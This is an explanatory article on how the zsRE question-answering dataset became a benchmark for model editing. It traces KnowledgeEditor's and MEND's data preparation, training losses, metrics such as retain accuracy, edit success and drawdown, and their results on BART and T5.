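# How KnowledgeEditor and MEND turned zsRE into a benchmark for model editing

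## What was zsRE, and why did it suit editors that learn from examples?

zsRE, short for Zero-Shot Relation Extraction, is a large collection of English questions and answers about facts in Wikipedia. Levy, Seo and colleagues (2017), in *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension*, built it to train programs that pull facts out of text. Since 2021 researchers have also used it for model editing, which means changing a trained model's answer to one input, and to rewordings of that input, while leaving its other answers alone.

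A language model stores factual information in its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, and some of that information is wrong or goes out of date. De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021), in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, describe a model that answered "Namibia" when asked for the capital of Namibia. Retraining a whole model to fix one answer takes a lot of computation. Fine-tuning, which here means training the model a little further on the one corrected example, takes much less, but Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, point out that it tends to overfit. The model may learn the new answer only for that exact wording, or its answers to unrelated questions may change.

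De Cao and his co-authors proposed KnowledgeEditor, and Mitchell and his colleagues at Stanford proposed MEND. Each is a hypernetwork editor, a separate network that takes one desired edit and outputs a change to the weights of another model, called the base model. The editor learns how to produce that change from a large number of sample edits rather than following a hand-written rule, so the source of the samples matters a great deal.

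The samples were used for closed-book question answering, in which the base model gets a question with no accompanying text and has to answer from the facts stored in its weights. If a passage supplied the answer, a change to those facts would be hard to detect.

### Questions made from relations

Relation extraction means filling a database with facts found in text. A relation is a type of fact, such as where someone studied or whom they married, and systems usually learned each type from labelled examples. Levy and colleagues recast the task as reading comprehension. For the relation "educated at", they asked "Where did x study?", replaced x with a name, and gave a model the question and a sentence that might contain the answer. If the sentence is "Turing obtained his PhD from Princeton" and the model answers "Princeton", it has extracted the fact.

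The dataset was cheap to build because crowd workers wrote questions for whole relations, with a blank for the name, instead of for single facts. After a round of checking, 1,192 templates remained for 120 relations, about ten per relation. They cost about $1,250 in total, or roughly a dollar each. Levy and colleagues then filled the blanks with entities from Wikidata, a public database of facts linked to Wikipedia, which produced over 30 million examples. One fact therefore usually came in several wordings, such as "What is x's job?" and "What did x do for a living?" Each example also carried a Wikipedia sentence. In the negative examples, the sentence did not answer the question, and the model had to recognise this.

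"Zero-shot" meant that the relations in the main benchmark's test set never occurred in its training set. A model trained on questions about schools and jobs might have to extract the names of people's spouses, using only a list of questions that defined the relation and no labelled examples of it. Models could do this, though less accurately than for relations they had trained on. Model editing doesn't particularly need this separation of relations, and De Cao and colleagues removed it when they re-split the data, though the dataset's name stayed the same.

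### From 30 million examples to about 150,000 records

The editing papers use a much smaller dataset. De Cao and colleagues report that the "original" zsRE has 147,909 training and 3,724 validation instances, exactly the counts that Petroni, Piktus and colleagues (2020) give in *KILT* for their own version. KILT is a benchmark that put eleven datasets into one format and tied them to a single snapshot of Wikipedia. zsRE almost certainly reached model editing through KILT, since De Cao co-wrote *KILT* and his editing paper also takes its fact-checking data from there.

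Petroni and colleagues threw out the negative examples, because a KILT system may search all of Wikipedia, so every question has an answer somewhere. They merged all the questions about one subject and one relation into a single record, so ten ways of asking where Turing studied count as one record. The record's main input is the subject's name and the relation, and the question wordings are in a separate field. They randomly assigned 84 relations to training, 12 to validation and 24 to testing. Finally, they dropped 679 validation records and 767 test records whose supporting sentence had no close match in the newer Wikipedia snapshot.

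These steps explain only part of the reduction. With about ten templates per relation, merging would cut 30 million examples to roughly three million, still about twenty times as many as KILT has. The KILT team most likely started from a sample. Levy's group had distributed its main benchmark as ten folds, separate from the full release, and KILT divides the relations as the original did.

Editing then drops the supporting sentence and keeps only the question and the answer, which makes the questions far harder. In KILT's tests, BART, a text-generating model from Facebook that had to answer from its weights, got 9.14% of the zsRE test items right. A system that first looked up passages in Wikipedia got 44.74%. BART's low accuracy matters less for editing than it would for a product that answers questions, because the task in editing is to replace whatever answer the model currently gives.

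### What a hypernetwork editor needs in training

Training runs in a loop. The editor receives an edit input, which is the question whose answer should change, and an edit label, which is the new answer wanted. It outputs a change to the base model's weights. The training program applies the change, puts other questions to the edited model, scores the results, and adjusts the editor so that the next change will score a little better. Mitchell and colleagues allow up to 500,000 steps of this kind. One record from their zsRE data contains everything that a step calls for:

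| Part | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Edit input and edit label | Which continent is Mount Andrews on? | South America |
| Paraphrase | In which continent is Mount Andrews located? | South America |
| Locality input | To which fictional work does Dennis Rickman belong in? | EastEnders |

The editor works from the first row alone. The training program holds back the paraphrase, a rewording that should receive the same new answer, and uses it to check that the edit carries over. The locality input is an unrelated question, here about a character in a British soap opera, and the model's response to it should stay as it was. (The odd grammar of that question is probably the mark of a template with a name dropped into the blank.)

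An editor that learns from examples needs many thousands of edits to train on, because training on a few dozen would give it little chance with a new one. The edits also have to be similar enough that learning to change one mountain's continent helps the editor change another's, and preferably somebody's birthplace too. zsRE has about 150,000 records, and its templates made them similar almost by accident. Nearly every record is a short question about one entity with a short answer.

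Every edit also needs a new answer, and the one in the table is false. A 1969 soil-site record from Landcare Research, a New Zealand institute, places Mount Andrews in the Transantarctic Mountains, at almost 86 degrees south. The error is harmless here because the editor has to learn how to turn a request into a change of weights, and a request works the same way whether or not its answer is true. Mitchell and colleagues make this point with a record that changes Ursula K. Le Guin's birthplace from Berkeley to Addis Ababa, which they consider a useful test of the general edit "change a person's birthplace". If new answers had to be true, there would be nothing to change wherever the base model was already right.

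The new answer has to be plausible. De Cao and colleagues argue that if the edit concerns a head of state, the substitute should be a person, not a random string. zsRE helps because the relation largely determines the kind of answer, so a question about a continent takes a continent. Both groups drew their substitutes from a question-answering model's high-ranking answers.

An editor trained largely on falsehoods might do worse on real corrections. Mitchell and colleagues tried MEND on actual errors of the base model, with the true answers as edit labels, and found that it performed reliably. They judged this by inspection, without a score, so it is limited evidence. Because these editors can insert false answers as well as true ones, someone could use them to plant false information in a model, as De Cao and colleagues acknowledge.

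Unrelated inputs are the easiest part to supply. The training program draws a second question at random. Each zsRE question concerns one entity and one relation, so the second will very rarely depend on the first.

To train the editor, the program has to work out which small changes to the editor's weights would improve the result. This requires a differentiable score, one that changes smoothly as the weights change. The probability that the edited model gives to the target answer, "South America", meets this requirement, whereas a score of right or wrong stays the same and then jumps. Any dataset with definite target answers allows this probability to be calculated.

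For the locality input, the program compares the model's probabilities before and after the edit. Comparing them for every answer the model could write is infeasible with free text, so Mitchell and colleagues compare them only along the tokens (words or pieces of words) of the recorded answer, here "EastEnders". KnowledgeEditor's training instead uses a short list of the model's most likely answers. Because the answers are short, both methods take little compute.

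### Why not another dataset?

Other question-answering collections would have met most of these needs about as well. De Cao and colleagues name three popular ones, SQuAD, Natural Questions and TriviaQA, and the only reason they give for preferring zsRE is that it comes with paraphrases written by people. Levy's crowd workers had produced these for a different purpose. An entry in Natural Questions, by comparison, is a query that someone typed into Google, in a single wording. With zsRE, a researcher can change a model's answer to one person's wording of a question and test the model on another's.

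Both groups also used FEVER, a fact-checking dataset of short claims such as "Nepal borders France". In KILT's version, every claim is either supported or refuted, because Petroni and colleagues removed claims that lacked enough evidence for a verdict. Having only two labels makes scoring easy, since a program can compare the model's probabilities before and after an edit exactly.

FEVER has no paraphrases, and because it has only two labels, an edit has only one alternative answer to aim for. Having two labels can also hide side effects. De Cao and colleagues note that a classifier's probability can shift substantially without flipping the label, whereas in a model that writes its answers, a minor change can alter which answer ranks first. Side effects are therefore easier to detect in a question-answering model.

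Running text fits the scheme even worse. For models that continue a passage, Mitchell and colleagues made about 68,000 edits from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Each edit's label is a ten-token continuation written by another language model. One label, about a Thai general's promotion, ends at "Deputy Attorney General. Later, he was replaced". A passage that breaks off mid-sentence has no natural rewording, so the group instead used the same passage with part of its opening removed. This checks whether the edit survives a shorter context, which is a much weaker test than rewording.

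In practice, zsRE's advantage was smaller than the stated reason for choosing it suggests. Only about 30% of the data De Cao and colleagues used had human paraphrases, so they generated more by machine. The full 2017 release had about ten templates per relation and could probably have supplied several wordings for most of its questions, but they used the smaller version from KILT, which could not.

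## How did KnowledgeEditor turn zsRE into an editing task?

According to *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), De Cao and colleagues were the first to use zsRE to evaluate a model's factual knowledge in this way. They already had the questions and correct answers, but had to train a base model, find a new answer for every question, and write paraphrases for the many questions that had none.

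### A new split and a base model

De Cao and colleagues first re-split the questions so that training and validation shared the same relations. They also added all the human-written paraphrases, and the totals rose from 147,909 training and 3,724 validation records to 244,173 and 27,644 questions. That is about 120,000 more, so the roughly 30% of records with human paraphrases must have had two or three extra wordings each on average.

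The new split makes the editor's task easier. An editor can train on thousands of birthplace edits and then be tested partly on other people's birthplaces, so its score is little evidence of how well it would handle a kind of fact it has never edited. De Cao and his co-authors also don't say whether they kept all the wordings of a fact on the same side of the split. If they didn't, some validation questions are rewordings of training questions.

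The base model was BART-base, the smaller version of BART, with 139 million parameters. After training on the new split, it answered 22.1% of the validation questions correctly, counting only exact matches with the recorded answer. Petroni and colleagues got 9.14% from a larger BART, and De Cao's group attributed the difference to the overlap in relations. BART-base was still wrong on nearly four in five questions before any editing, which matters a good deal for interpreting the editing scores. For FEVER, they trained BERT-base, a model with 110 million parameters, to label claims true or false, and it was right 77.1% of the time.

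### Paraphrases by way of German

For the questions without human paraphrases, and for all of FEVER, De Cao and colleagues used back-translation, translating each English sentence into German and back to get a new wording. They used ready-made translation models with beam search, a decoding method that keeps several high-probability outputs and ranks them. Keeping five outputs at a time gave them 25 candidates per question, presumably five German versions with five English versions of each.

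The KnowledgeEditor paper then kept only the candidate paraphrases that the base model already answered in the same way as the original question. For the model that gave "Namibia" as the capital of Namibia, a paraphrase such as "What is Namibia's capital city?" would be kept only if the unedited model also answered "Namibia" to it.

Such a filter is useful because a mistranslated question will often get a different answer. But it also removes good rewordings when the base model answers them inconsistently, as small models often do. Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, trained their own BART-base on zsRE and found that it gave the same answer to both questions in a pair of human paraphrases only 69.5% of the time. The figure was 91.8% when its answer to the main question was right and 61.4% when it was wrong. The paraphrases that pass the filter are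 the ones the model already answers the same way, and those answers might be easier to change together.

It is uncertain how much this helped, but it probably didn't help much on zsRE. Hase and colleagues edited models with a modified KnowledgeEditor and found that consistency on zsRE rose after an edit regardless of how consistent the answers had been before. Prior consistency did matter on Wikidata5m, which has more varied aliases and synonyms. Consistency after the edit was 90.1% where the model had been fully consistent beforehand and 77.1% where it had been totally inconsistent. KnowledgeEditor also scored higher on the human paraphrases than on the filtered machine ones. De Cao's group suspected that some of the machine paraphrases were clumsy or had changed meaning, so the filter evidently didn't catch everything.

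### New answers from further down the list

Beam search also supplied the edit labels. BART-base produced a ranked list of answers to each question, and De Cao and colleagues used every answer below the top one as a possible replacement for it. The lower-ranked answers usually have the right type, so a question about a city gets another city, though they note that this isn't guaranteed. An edit corrects an error if the replacement happens to be the right answer. Otherwise it installs a false answer, often in place of another false one. For FEVER, they flipped the label instead.

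The two editing papers differ on how these answers were produced. In an appendix, Mitchell and colleagues write that De Cao's group generated them with BART "followed by manual human filtering", and that the types match in practice. The KnowledgeEditor paper mentions no filtering by hand and says only that a matching type is likely, which fits an unfiltered list better. Checking several candidates for each of more than 270,000 questions would have been an enormous job. Someone may have filtered part of the released data without reporting it, but it would be unwise to assume that a person has looked at every edit label.

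Taking answers from the beam also makes the test somewhat easier, because the model already assigns them fairly high probability. Hase and colleagues found that their modified editor succeeded on 97.41% of zsRE edits when the new answer came from the beam and on 94.46% when it had to replace a wrong answer with the correct one, which is roughly double the failure rate.

### How the editor computes a change

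Suppose the edit changes the answer to "What is the capital of Namibia?" from "Namibia" to "Windhoek". KnowledgeEditor receives the question, the current answer and the new answer as one piece of text. An LSTM, a network that processes text one token at a time, goes through it in both directions and condenses it into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the edit.

Meanwhile the program computes the gradient for the new answer. For every weight in the base model, the gradient gives the direction and rate at which a small change would make "Windhoek" more or less likely. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights by following the gradient, step after step. KnowledgeEditor reshapes it first. For each weight matrix W that it may edit, the change is

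ΔW = g × (A ⊙ G + B)

where G is the gradient for that matrix and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. A rescales the gradient, B adds a shift that doesn't depend on the gradient, and g is a gate between 0 and 1 that can leave the matrix almost untouched. Five small networks compute the parts of A, B and g from the LSTM's vector. The entries of A can be positive, negative or near zero, so the editor can follow the gradient for some weights and reverse or ignore it for others.

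The editor outputs two vectors and builds A by multiplying every number in one by every number in the other. For a matrix with 768 rows and 768 columns, the basic width of BART-base, it outputs 1,536 numbers instead of the 589,824 needed to produce A directly. It builds B in the same way. This method limits A to matrices in which each row is a multiple of every other row.

Mitchell and colleagues describe KnowledgeEditor as not conditioning directly on the gradient. This is consistent with the equation, because the networks that choose A, B and g use only the text of the edit, and the gradient enters the update later, at the multiplication. The gradient is still important. When De Cao and colleagues removed it, training on FEVER took about ten times as long to reach the same accuracy, and on question answering the editor never got above 75% success or 50% retain accuracy.

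For BART-base, the editor has 67 million parameters, nearly half as many as the model it edits, and it doesn't change the embeddings (the vectors that stand for words and positions). Training the editor took about three days on four graphics cards, compared with three hours to train BART-base on the questions. The editor only has to be trained once, and each edit afterwards is a single quick update.

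### Training under a limit

During training the editor has to make new answers likely without disturbing anything else. De Cao and colleagues wrote this as a constrained problem:

minimise L(θ′) subject to C(θ, θ′) ≤ m

θ is the original weights and θ′ is the weights after the edit. L is the loss on the new answer, which is small when the edited model gives "Windhoek" a high probability. In one version of the editor, L also includes the losses on the paraphrases. C measures how much the edit changes the model's outputs on other questions, and the margin m is the largest change allowed.

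For C they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For one unrelated question it is

Σ p(c) log [p(c) / p′(c)]

where the sum runs over possible answers c, p(c) is the probability of that answer before the edit, and p′(c) is its probability afterwards. The result is zero if nothing has changed. Suppose BERT-base gave a FEVER claim a 60% chance of being true before an edit and 51% afterwards. The label is still "true", but the divergence is about 0.016, so the training program registers a shift that a count of changed labels would miss. De Cao's group wanted to preserve the probabilities themselves because other software may depend on them.

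Limiting how far the weights move does not reliably protect a model's other answers. Neural networks are highly nonlinear, so a tiny change to the weights can alter many answers while a larger change elsewhere alters hardly any. De Cao and his co-authors trained the same editor with a limit on the overall size of the weight change instead of the KL limit. It made 99.10% of the zsRE edits but kept only 46.66% of the model's other answers, compared with 98.73% under the KL limit. On FEVER it kept 45.10% of the labels, which is worse than flipping a coin. They report only one setting of the weight limit, and a stricter one would presumably have preserved more answers but made more edits fail. Even so, tuning alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 52 points.

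Checking the limit on every other question at every step would take far too long, so the program checks a random batch. It also turns the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight:

L + λ (C − m)

Training adjusts the editor to reduce this total and adjusts λ, which cannot go below zero, to increase the total. λ grows while C is over the margin, which strengthens the penalty, and shrinks once C is under the margin, so that training can focus on making the edit.

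If the margin m is too strict at the start, the editor may never learn to make edits, and if it is too loose, the edits will do damage. KnowledgeEditor therefore started with a loose margin and tightened it gradually, a method called margin annealing. Whenever the editor succeeded on more than 90% of validation edits, the program multiplied the margin by 0.8. For question answering, the margin went from 0.001 to 0.00001, which takes about 21 cuts. For FEVER, it went from 0.1 to 0.001, so the average shift of 0.016 in the example would have been acceptable early in training but not by the end.

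### The four metrics

De Cao and colleagues scored each method in four ways:

- Success rate is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer to the edit input.
- Retain accuracy is the share of other questions whose answers stay the same, whether those answers were right or wrong.
- Equivalence accuracy is the share of paraphrases that receive the new answer.
- Performance deterioration is the relative loss of accuracy, or 1 minus the edited model's accuracy divided by the original model's accuracy.

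Researchers later settled on other names. In *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks*, Mazzia, Pedrani and colleagues (2023) use "reliability" for success on the edit itself, "generality" for success on similar inputs and "locality" for leaving outputs on all other inputs unchanged.

Retain accuracy was the unusual metric because it checked whether the model's other answers stayed the same. Earlier work had checked whether a model stayed accurate, but De Cao's group argued that this misses changes among answers that were already wrong. A company that has tested and analysed a model's behaviour may want all of it to stay the same, including the known mistakes.

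### Results on question answering

The paper compares KnowledgeEditor with fine-tuning, which stopped when the answer changed or after 100 steps. One version of fine-tuning updated every layer of BART-base, and another updated only the first layer, which had worked best in a search over layers. The figures below are percentages.

| Method | Success rate | Retain accuracy | Equivalence accuracy (machine / human paraphrases) | Performance deterioration |
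|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, first layer | 98.68 | 91.43 | 89.86 / 93.59 | 0.41 |
| Fine-tuning, all layers | 100.0 | 67.55 | 97.77 / 98.84 | 4.50 |
| KnowledgeEditor | 94.65 | 98.73 | 86.50 / 92.06 | 0.11 |
| KnowledgeEditor, trained on paraphrases | 94.12 | 98.56 | 91.20 / 94.53 | 0.17 |
| KnowledgeEditor, trained on paraphrases, repeated updates | 99.55 | 97.68 | 93.46 / 97.10 | 0.95 |

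KnowledgeEditor's clear advantage is that its basic form changed only 1.27% of the other answers, while first-layer fine-tuning changed 8.57%. The basic editor did slightly worse on success rate and on paraphrases, but it updates the model only once per edit. When the researchers let it repeat the update until the answer changed, as fine-tuning does, its success rate rose above 99%.

Adding paraphrases to the training raised equivalence accuracy by 4.7 points on machine paraphrases and by about 2.5 on human ones, but lowered the success rate by roughly half a point. De Cao and colleagues describe the improvement on machine paraphrases as more than 30%, which is correct only as a relative reduction in errors, from 13.5% to 8.8%. With both additions, KnowledgeEditor beat first-layer fine-tuning on every measure except performance deterioration.

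On FEVER, fine-tuning the first layer kept 99.44% of the other labels but gave only 42.24% of the paraphrases the new label. KnowledgeEditor reached 82.69% on paraphrases, and 95.25% after training on them. The usual complaint that fine-tuning learns only the exact wording therefore holds on FEVER but hardly at all on zsRE, where the problem with fine-tuning was side effects.

The best method depends on how the four metrics are weighted. De Cao and his co-authors drew 1,000 random sets of weights, and their full method beat all the others on question answering in about 88% of them. That is a reasonable way to avoid picking convenient weights, but someone who cares mostly about paraphrases could still prefer full fine-tuning.

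The fine-tuning that De Cao's group used for comparison may also have been weaker than necessary. Hase and colleagues tuned ordinary gradient descent more thoroughly and tested both methods on replacing wrong zsRE answers with correct ones, one edit at a time. Gradient descent succeeded on 99.36% of the edits, against 84.73% for KnowledgeEditor, and kept slightly more of the other answers, 74.73% against 71.55%. KnowledgeEditor had kept far more, 98.73%, in the original paper. One likely reason for the difference is that Hase's group chose their settings by edit success and accuracy, without counting retained answers on zsRE, whereas De Cao's group chose settings that retained them. All these results come from single edits to a small model, and KnowledgeEditor later did badly on much larger models and on several edits in a row.

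### Why accuracy hides most of the side effects

Full fine-tuning has a retain accuracy of 67.55%, so about a third of the model's other answers changed after a single edit. Its performance deterioration is only 4.5%. Both can be true because the deterioration is relative to an accuracy of 22.1%, so accuracy fell by about one percentage point, to 22.1 × (1 − 0.045) ≈ 21.1%.

Out of 1,000 questions, the model would have answered 221 correctly before the edit and about 211 afterwards, while about 325 answers would have changed. Most of those changes were probably from one wrong answer to another. Hase and colleagues saw this pattern directly in their own zsRE tests, where about 96% of correct answers stayed the same after an edit, but only about 75% of incorrect ones did.

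When a model gets most zsRE questions wrong, a small loss of accuracy is weak evidence that an edit left its other answers alone. If BART-base had instead been right 90% of the time, an edit that changed a third of its answers would have lowered its accuracy by at least 12 points, even if every wrong answer had become right.

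## How did MEND use the same data, and what do edit success and drawdown measure?

MEND (Model Editor Networks with Gradient Decomposition) uses the zsRE files that De Cao's group released. Mitchell and colleagues kept the split, the back-translated paraphrases, the substitute answers from BART-base's ranked lists and the trained BART-base model. They then tried the same edits on models up to about 80 times the size of BART-base.

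The larger models were two versions of T5, a text-generating model from Google. T5-XL has 2.8 billion parameters and T5-XXL has 11 billion. Both had learned to answer questions from Natural Questions, not zsRE, so Mitchell and colleagues measured damage with locality inputs from Natural Questions. For example, they might edit a mountain's continent, then test whether T5 still answered people's Google queries correctly.

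The experiment code released as *MEND* (Mitchell, 2022) makes this switch only for testing. During training, the locality inputs still come from zsRE. The code also reuses paraphrases and new answers made for BART-base without adapting them to T5. BART-base answered each paraphrase in the same way as the original question, but T5 may not. Each new answer is a random pick from BART-base's lower-ranked answers, and T5 may occasionally give that answer already, which leaves nothing to change.

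### Two vectors instead of a matrix

KnowledgeEditor uses the text of the edit to determine how to reshape the gradient. MEND's editor takes the gradient itself as input, which is hard because gradients are huge. A d × d weight matrix has a gradient with d² entries, and d is around 10,000 in some models, so the gradient for one matrix can have 100 million entries. Mitchell and colleagues calculate that even a simple editor with no hidden layers would need 2d³ weights for such a matrix. For d = 10,000, that is two trillion weights, about 180 times as many as T5-XXL has.

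They got around this with a known fact about gradients. A layer multiplies an input vector u by its weight matrix W to produce an output vector. Let δ be the vector that gives the rate at which the loss changes with each of those outputs. The weight in row i and column j multiplies the j-th input and adds the result to the i-th output, so for a single token its gradient is δᵢ × uⱼ. The whole gradient is therefore

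G = δ uᵀ

This is called an outer product, and a matrix of this form has rank one. The 2d numbers in the two vectors determine all d² entries.

Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and for one token u = (2, 1) and δ = (0.5, −1). The gradient is:

| | Input 1 (u₁ = 2) | Input 2 (u₂ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1 (δ₁ = 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Output 2 (δ₂ = −1) | −2 | −1 |

Fine-tuning would subtract a small multiple of this matrix, say 0.1 times the matrix, from W. This would change the layer's output for the edit token by (−0.25, 0.5), as intended, but it would also change the output for an unrelated token with the input (0, 1) by (−0.05, 0.1).

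Now suppose the editor replaces u with (2, 0) and leaves δ alone. The second column of the matrix becomes zero, so the output for the unrelated token doesn't change, while the output for the edit token still changes by (−0.2, 0.4). The editor can therefore alter u to control which inputs the edit affects and δ to control how their outputs change. In a real model, the vectors for different tokens overlap a great deal, so such a clean separation is unlikely and the editor has to learn a compromise.

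MEND's editor joins u and δ into one vector of length 2d, passes it through a small network with one hidden layer, and splits the result into two new vectors, u* and δ*. The edited matrix is

W′ = W − α Σ δ* u*ᵀ

where the sum runs over the tokens and α is a step size that the editor learns for each layer. Because each token contributes its own pair of vectors, the complete edit can have a rank above one. The network starts out as the identity function, so before any training it returns the gradient it was given, apart from a rescaling of the input. Matrices of the same shape share one editor network, with small adjustments for each layer. In BART-base and T5, MEND edits eight matrices, all in the last two blocks of the encoder (which processes the question) and the last two of the decoder (which writes the answer).

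KnowledgeEditor's mask A and shift B are also rank-one matrices, but KnowledgeEditor builds them from the text of the edit. For a single token, multiplying the gradient by A amounts to rescaling each entry of u and δ separately. KnowledgeEditor could also have turned (2, 1) into (2, 0) in the example, but it would have had to compute that rescaling from the text alone and use the same one for every token in the edit. MEND computes new vectors for each token from the token's original vectors, and the new ones can be quite different.

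### The training loop

Each training step goes as follows:

1. The program draws an edit, a paraphrase of it and an unrelated question.
2. It runs the base model on the edit input and edit label, and records u and δ for every token in the layers it may edit.
3. The editor transforms these vectors, and the program applies the resulting change to the weights.
4. The program computes the edit loss, −log p′(new answer | paraphrase), where p′ is the edited model's probability.
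5. It computes the locality loss, which is the KL divergence between the model's outputs on the unrelated question before and after the edit.
6. It adjusts the editor to reduce 0.1 × edit loss + locality loss.

The edit loss always uses a paraphrase, whereas De Cao's group had treated training on paraphrases as an optional extra.

MEND keeps the weight on the edit loss fixed at 0.1, whereas KnowledgeEditor adjusted its penalty and tightened its margin during training. If the new answer has a probability of 1% after an edit, the edit loss adds about 0.46 to the total loss. At 90% it adds only about 0.01, so once an edit works, training serves almost entirely to keep other answers unchanged.

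Since an exact KL divergence is infeasible for free text, the program computes the locality loss along the recorded answer y, one token at a time:

L_loc = (1/T) Σₜ Σᵥ p(v | x, y₍<ₜ₎) log [p(v | x, y₍<ₜ₎) / p′(v | x, y₍<ₜ₎)]

Here x is the unrelated question, T is the number of tokens in the recorded answer, v runs over the whole vocabulary, and y₍<ₜ₎ is the answer's tokens before position t. At the first position, the comparison includes the first token of the model's preferred answer, right or wrong. At each later position, it covers only the model's predictions given the preceding tokens of the recorded answer. If the model's own answer was wrong, the edit could therefore change the end of that answer without adding much to the loss.

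### Edit success

Mitchell and colleagues call the set of paraphrases, each paired with the new answer, the equivalence neighborhood of the edit. Edit success (ES) is the edited model's average accuracy on the edit input and this neighborhood:

ES = average of 1{the edited model's most probable answer to x′ is y′}

The average covers the edit and its paraphrases, and the expression in braces counts as 1 if it is true and 0 if it isn't. In one of their examples, the edit changes the answer to "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" to "Boris Johnson", and "Who is the UK PM?" is a paraphrase. If the edited model gave the new answer to the original question and to two of three paraphrases, the edit's ES would be 0.75.

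De Cao's group had reported success on the edit and on its paraphrases separately. Edit success (ES) combines them, which loses information and makes the score depend on the number of paraphrases. An editor that always changes the answer to the original question but never to a paraphrase would have an ES of 0.5 with one paraphrase per edit and 0.25 with three.

In Mitchell's code, that editor would score zero. By default, the code picks one paraphrase at random for each edit and scores only that, not the edit input. The published scores probably came from this setting. If so, they are closer to De Cao's equivalence accuracy than to the formula, and somewhat harder to achieve.

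The code computes accuracy with teacher forcing, which means scoring each word of an answer while feeding the model the correct preceding words. This can inflate scores when each word counts separately. For example, if the edit label is "South America" and the edited model would have written "North America", it gets the first word wrong. But once the code feeds it "South", the model will almost certainly continue with "America" and get half marks for a wrong answer.

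Mitchell's code avoids this problem by giving credit only if every token of the answer matches. Teacher forcing then makes no difference to the score, because if the right token is the model's top choice at every step, the model would write the same answer on its own by always taking its top choice. A high ES therefore means that the model would produce the full new answer, at least when it chooses tokens this way.

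### Drawdown

Drawdown (DD) measures damage to the model's performance on other data. For question answering it is a fall in accuracy:

DD = accuracy of the base model − accuracy of the edited model

For models that continue a passage, drawdown is the rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The perplexity of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, rose by 0.031 after an edit with MEND and by 0.125 after fine-tuning.

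Accuracy drawdown is similar to De Cao's performance deterioration, but it is an absolute difference rather than a relative one, so a drawdown of 0.01 is one percentage point. The same loss of accuracy therefore gives a smaller number, and the 4.5% deterioration that De Cao's group found after full fine-tuning would be a drawdown of only about 0.010.

Like performance deterioration, drawdown does not count cases where an edit replaces one wrong answer with another, while retain accuracy does. Gains also cancel losses, so an edit that made ten correct answers wrong and ten wrong answers correct would have a drawdown of zero.

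MEND's training discourages such changes, since the locality loss compares probabilities whether or not the model's answer was right. But Mitchell and colleagues didn't include retain accuracy in their main results, so it is hard to say how well this worked.

### Single edits on zsRE

Mitchell and colleagues compared MEND with KnowledgeEditor and with two forms of fine-tuning, limited to 100 steps. One of these added a KL penalty on unrelated questions, which requires access to the training data at the time of the edit. They also tried Editable Neural Networks, a method from 2020 that trains the base model itself so that later fine-tuning makes cleaner edits. It needed too much memory for the large T5 models. Each cell gives edit success, followed by drawdown:

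| Method | BART-base (139 million) | T5-XL (2.8 billion) | T5-XXL (11 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.96 / < 0.001 | 0.58 / < 0.001 | 0.87 / < 0.001 |
| Fine-tuning with KL penalty | 0.89 / < 0.001 | 0.55 / < 0.001 | 0.85 / < 0.001 |
| Editable Neural Networks | 0.99 / < 0.001 | – | – |
| KnowledgeEditor | 0.98 / < 0.001 | 0.03 / < 0.001 | 0.04 / < 0.001 |
| MEND | 0.98 / 0.002 | 0.88 / 0.001 | 0.89 / < 0.001 |

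On BART-base, MEND and KnowledgeEditor have the same edit success, and MEND has slightly more drawdown. I don't think differences of a hundredth mean much, because another table in the same paper lists MEND with edit success above 0.99 and drawdown of 0.001 on the same task.

On the T5 models, KnowledgeEditor failed almost completely, while MEND still worked. This is the strongest zsRE evidence for MEND's design, although the comparison may have put KnowledgeEditor at a disadvantage. Mitchell's code adapts the network from De Cao's group but trains it with MEND's fixed weighting and without the gradually tightened margin. KnowledgeEditor also takes the base model's current answer as input, but the code reads that answer from the stored data, so when the base model was T5, KnowledgeEditor received BART-base's old answer instead of T5's.

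The training recipe can't fully explain KnowledgeEditor's poor results on T5, because the same code also covers BART-base, where it reached an edit success of 0.98. But these results don't show how KnowledgeEditor would have done on T5 with its original training and the right inputs. Its tiny drawdown doesn't show that it edits well either, because an editor that hardly changes the model will do little damage.

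Fine-tuning did much better than KnowledgeEditor on both T5 models. On T5-XL its edit success (ES) was 30 points below MEND's, which Mitchell and colleagues attributed to trouble with some of the paraphrases. The share of paraphrases that got the new answer depends on how they computed ES. If the score covers only paraphrases, as in the code, the share was 58%. If it averages the edit input with one paraphrase, and fine-tuning always fixed the edit input, the share was only 16%.

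On T5-XXL, fine-tuning came within two points of MEND, with no measurable drawdown. This result is hard to reconcile with the abstract's claim that MEND is the only approach that effectively edits models with more than 10 billion parameters, because T5-XXL is the only model of that size in the main comparison. MEND still has a practical advantage because it makes each edit in one update, while fine-tuning may take up to 100. However, it needs training first, which takes less than a day on a single graphics card.

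Mitchell and colleagues suggest that drawdown on T5 was near zero because the models may not have finished learning to answer questions, so an edit might also give them a little extra training in the task. Any benefit from this would offset damage elsewhere, since drawdown measures only the net effect. This could be part of the explanation, but four of the five methods also had a drawdown below 0.001 on BART-base, which De Cao's group had trained on zsRE itself. A simpler explanation is that one edit rarely turns a right answer into a wrong one, especially when the model has few right answers to begin with.

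### Many edits at once

Someone maintaining a model would probably want to correct more than one answer. To make several edits together, MEND computes the change for each one separately and adds the changes up. Mitchell and colleagues tested this on BART-base, training a separate editor for each batch size:

| Edits at once | MEND: ES / DD | Editable Neural Networks: ES / DD |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 / 0.002 | 0.99 / < 0.001 |
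| 5 | 0.97 / 0.005 | 0.94 / 0.007 |
| 25 | 0.89 / 0.011 | 0.35 / 0.005 |
| 75 | 0.78 / 0.011 | 0.16 / 0.005 |
| 125 | 0.67 / 0.012 | 0.11 / 0.006 |

Each edit changes the same eight matrices, so the edits increasingly interfere with one another. The number of edits that work still keeps rising, from about 22 out of 25 to about 84 out of 125. With Editable Neural Networks, only about 14 out of 125 work.

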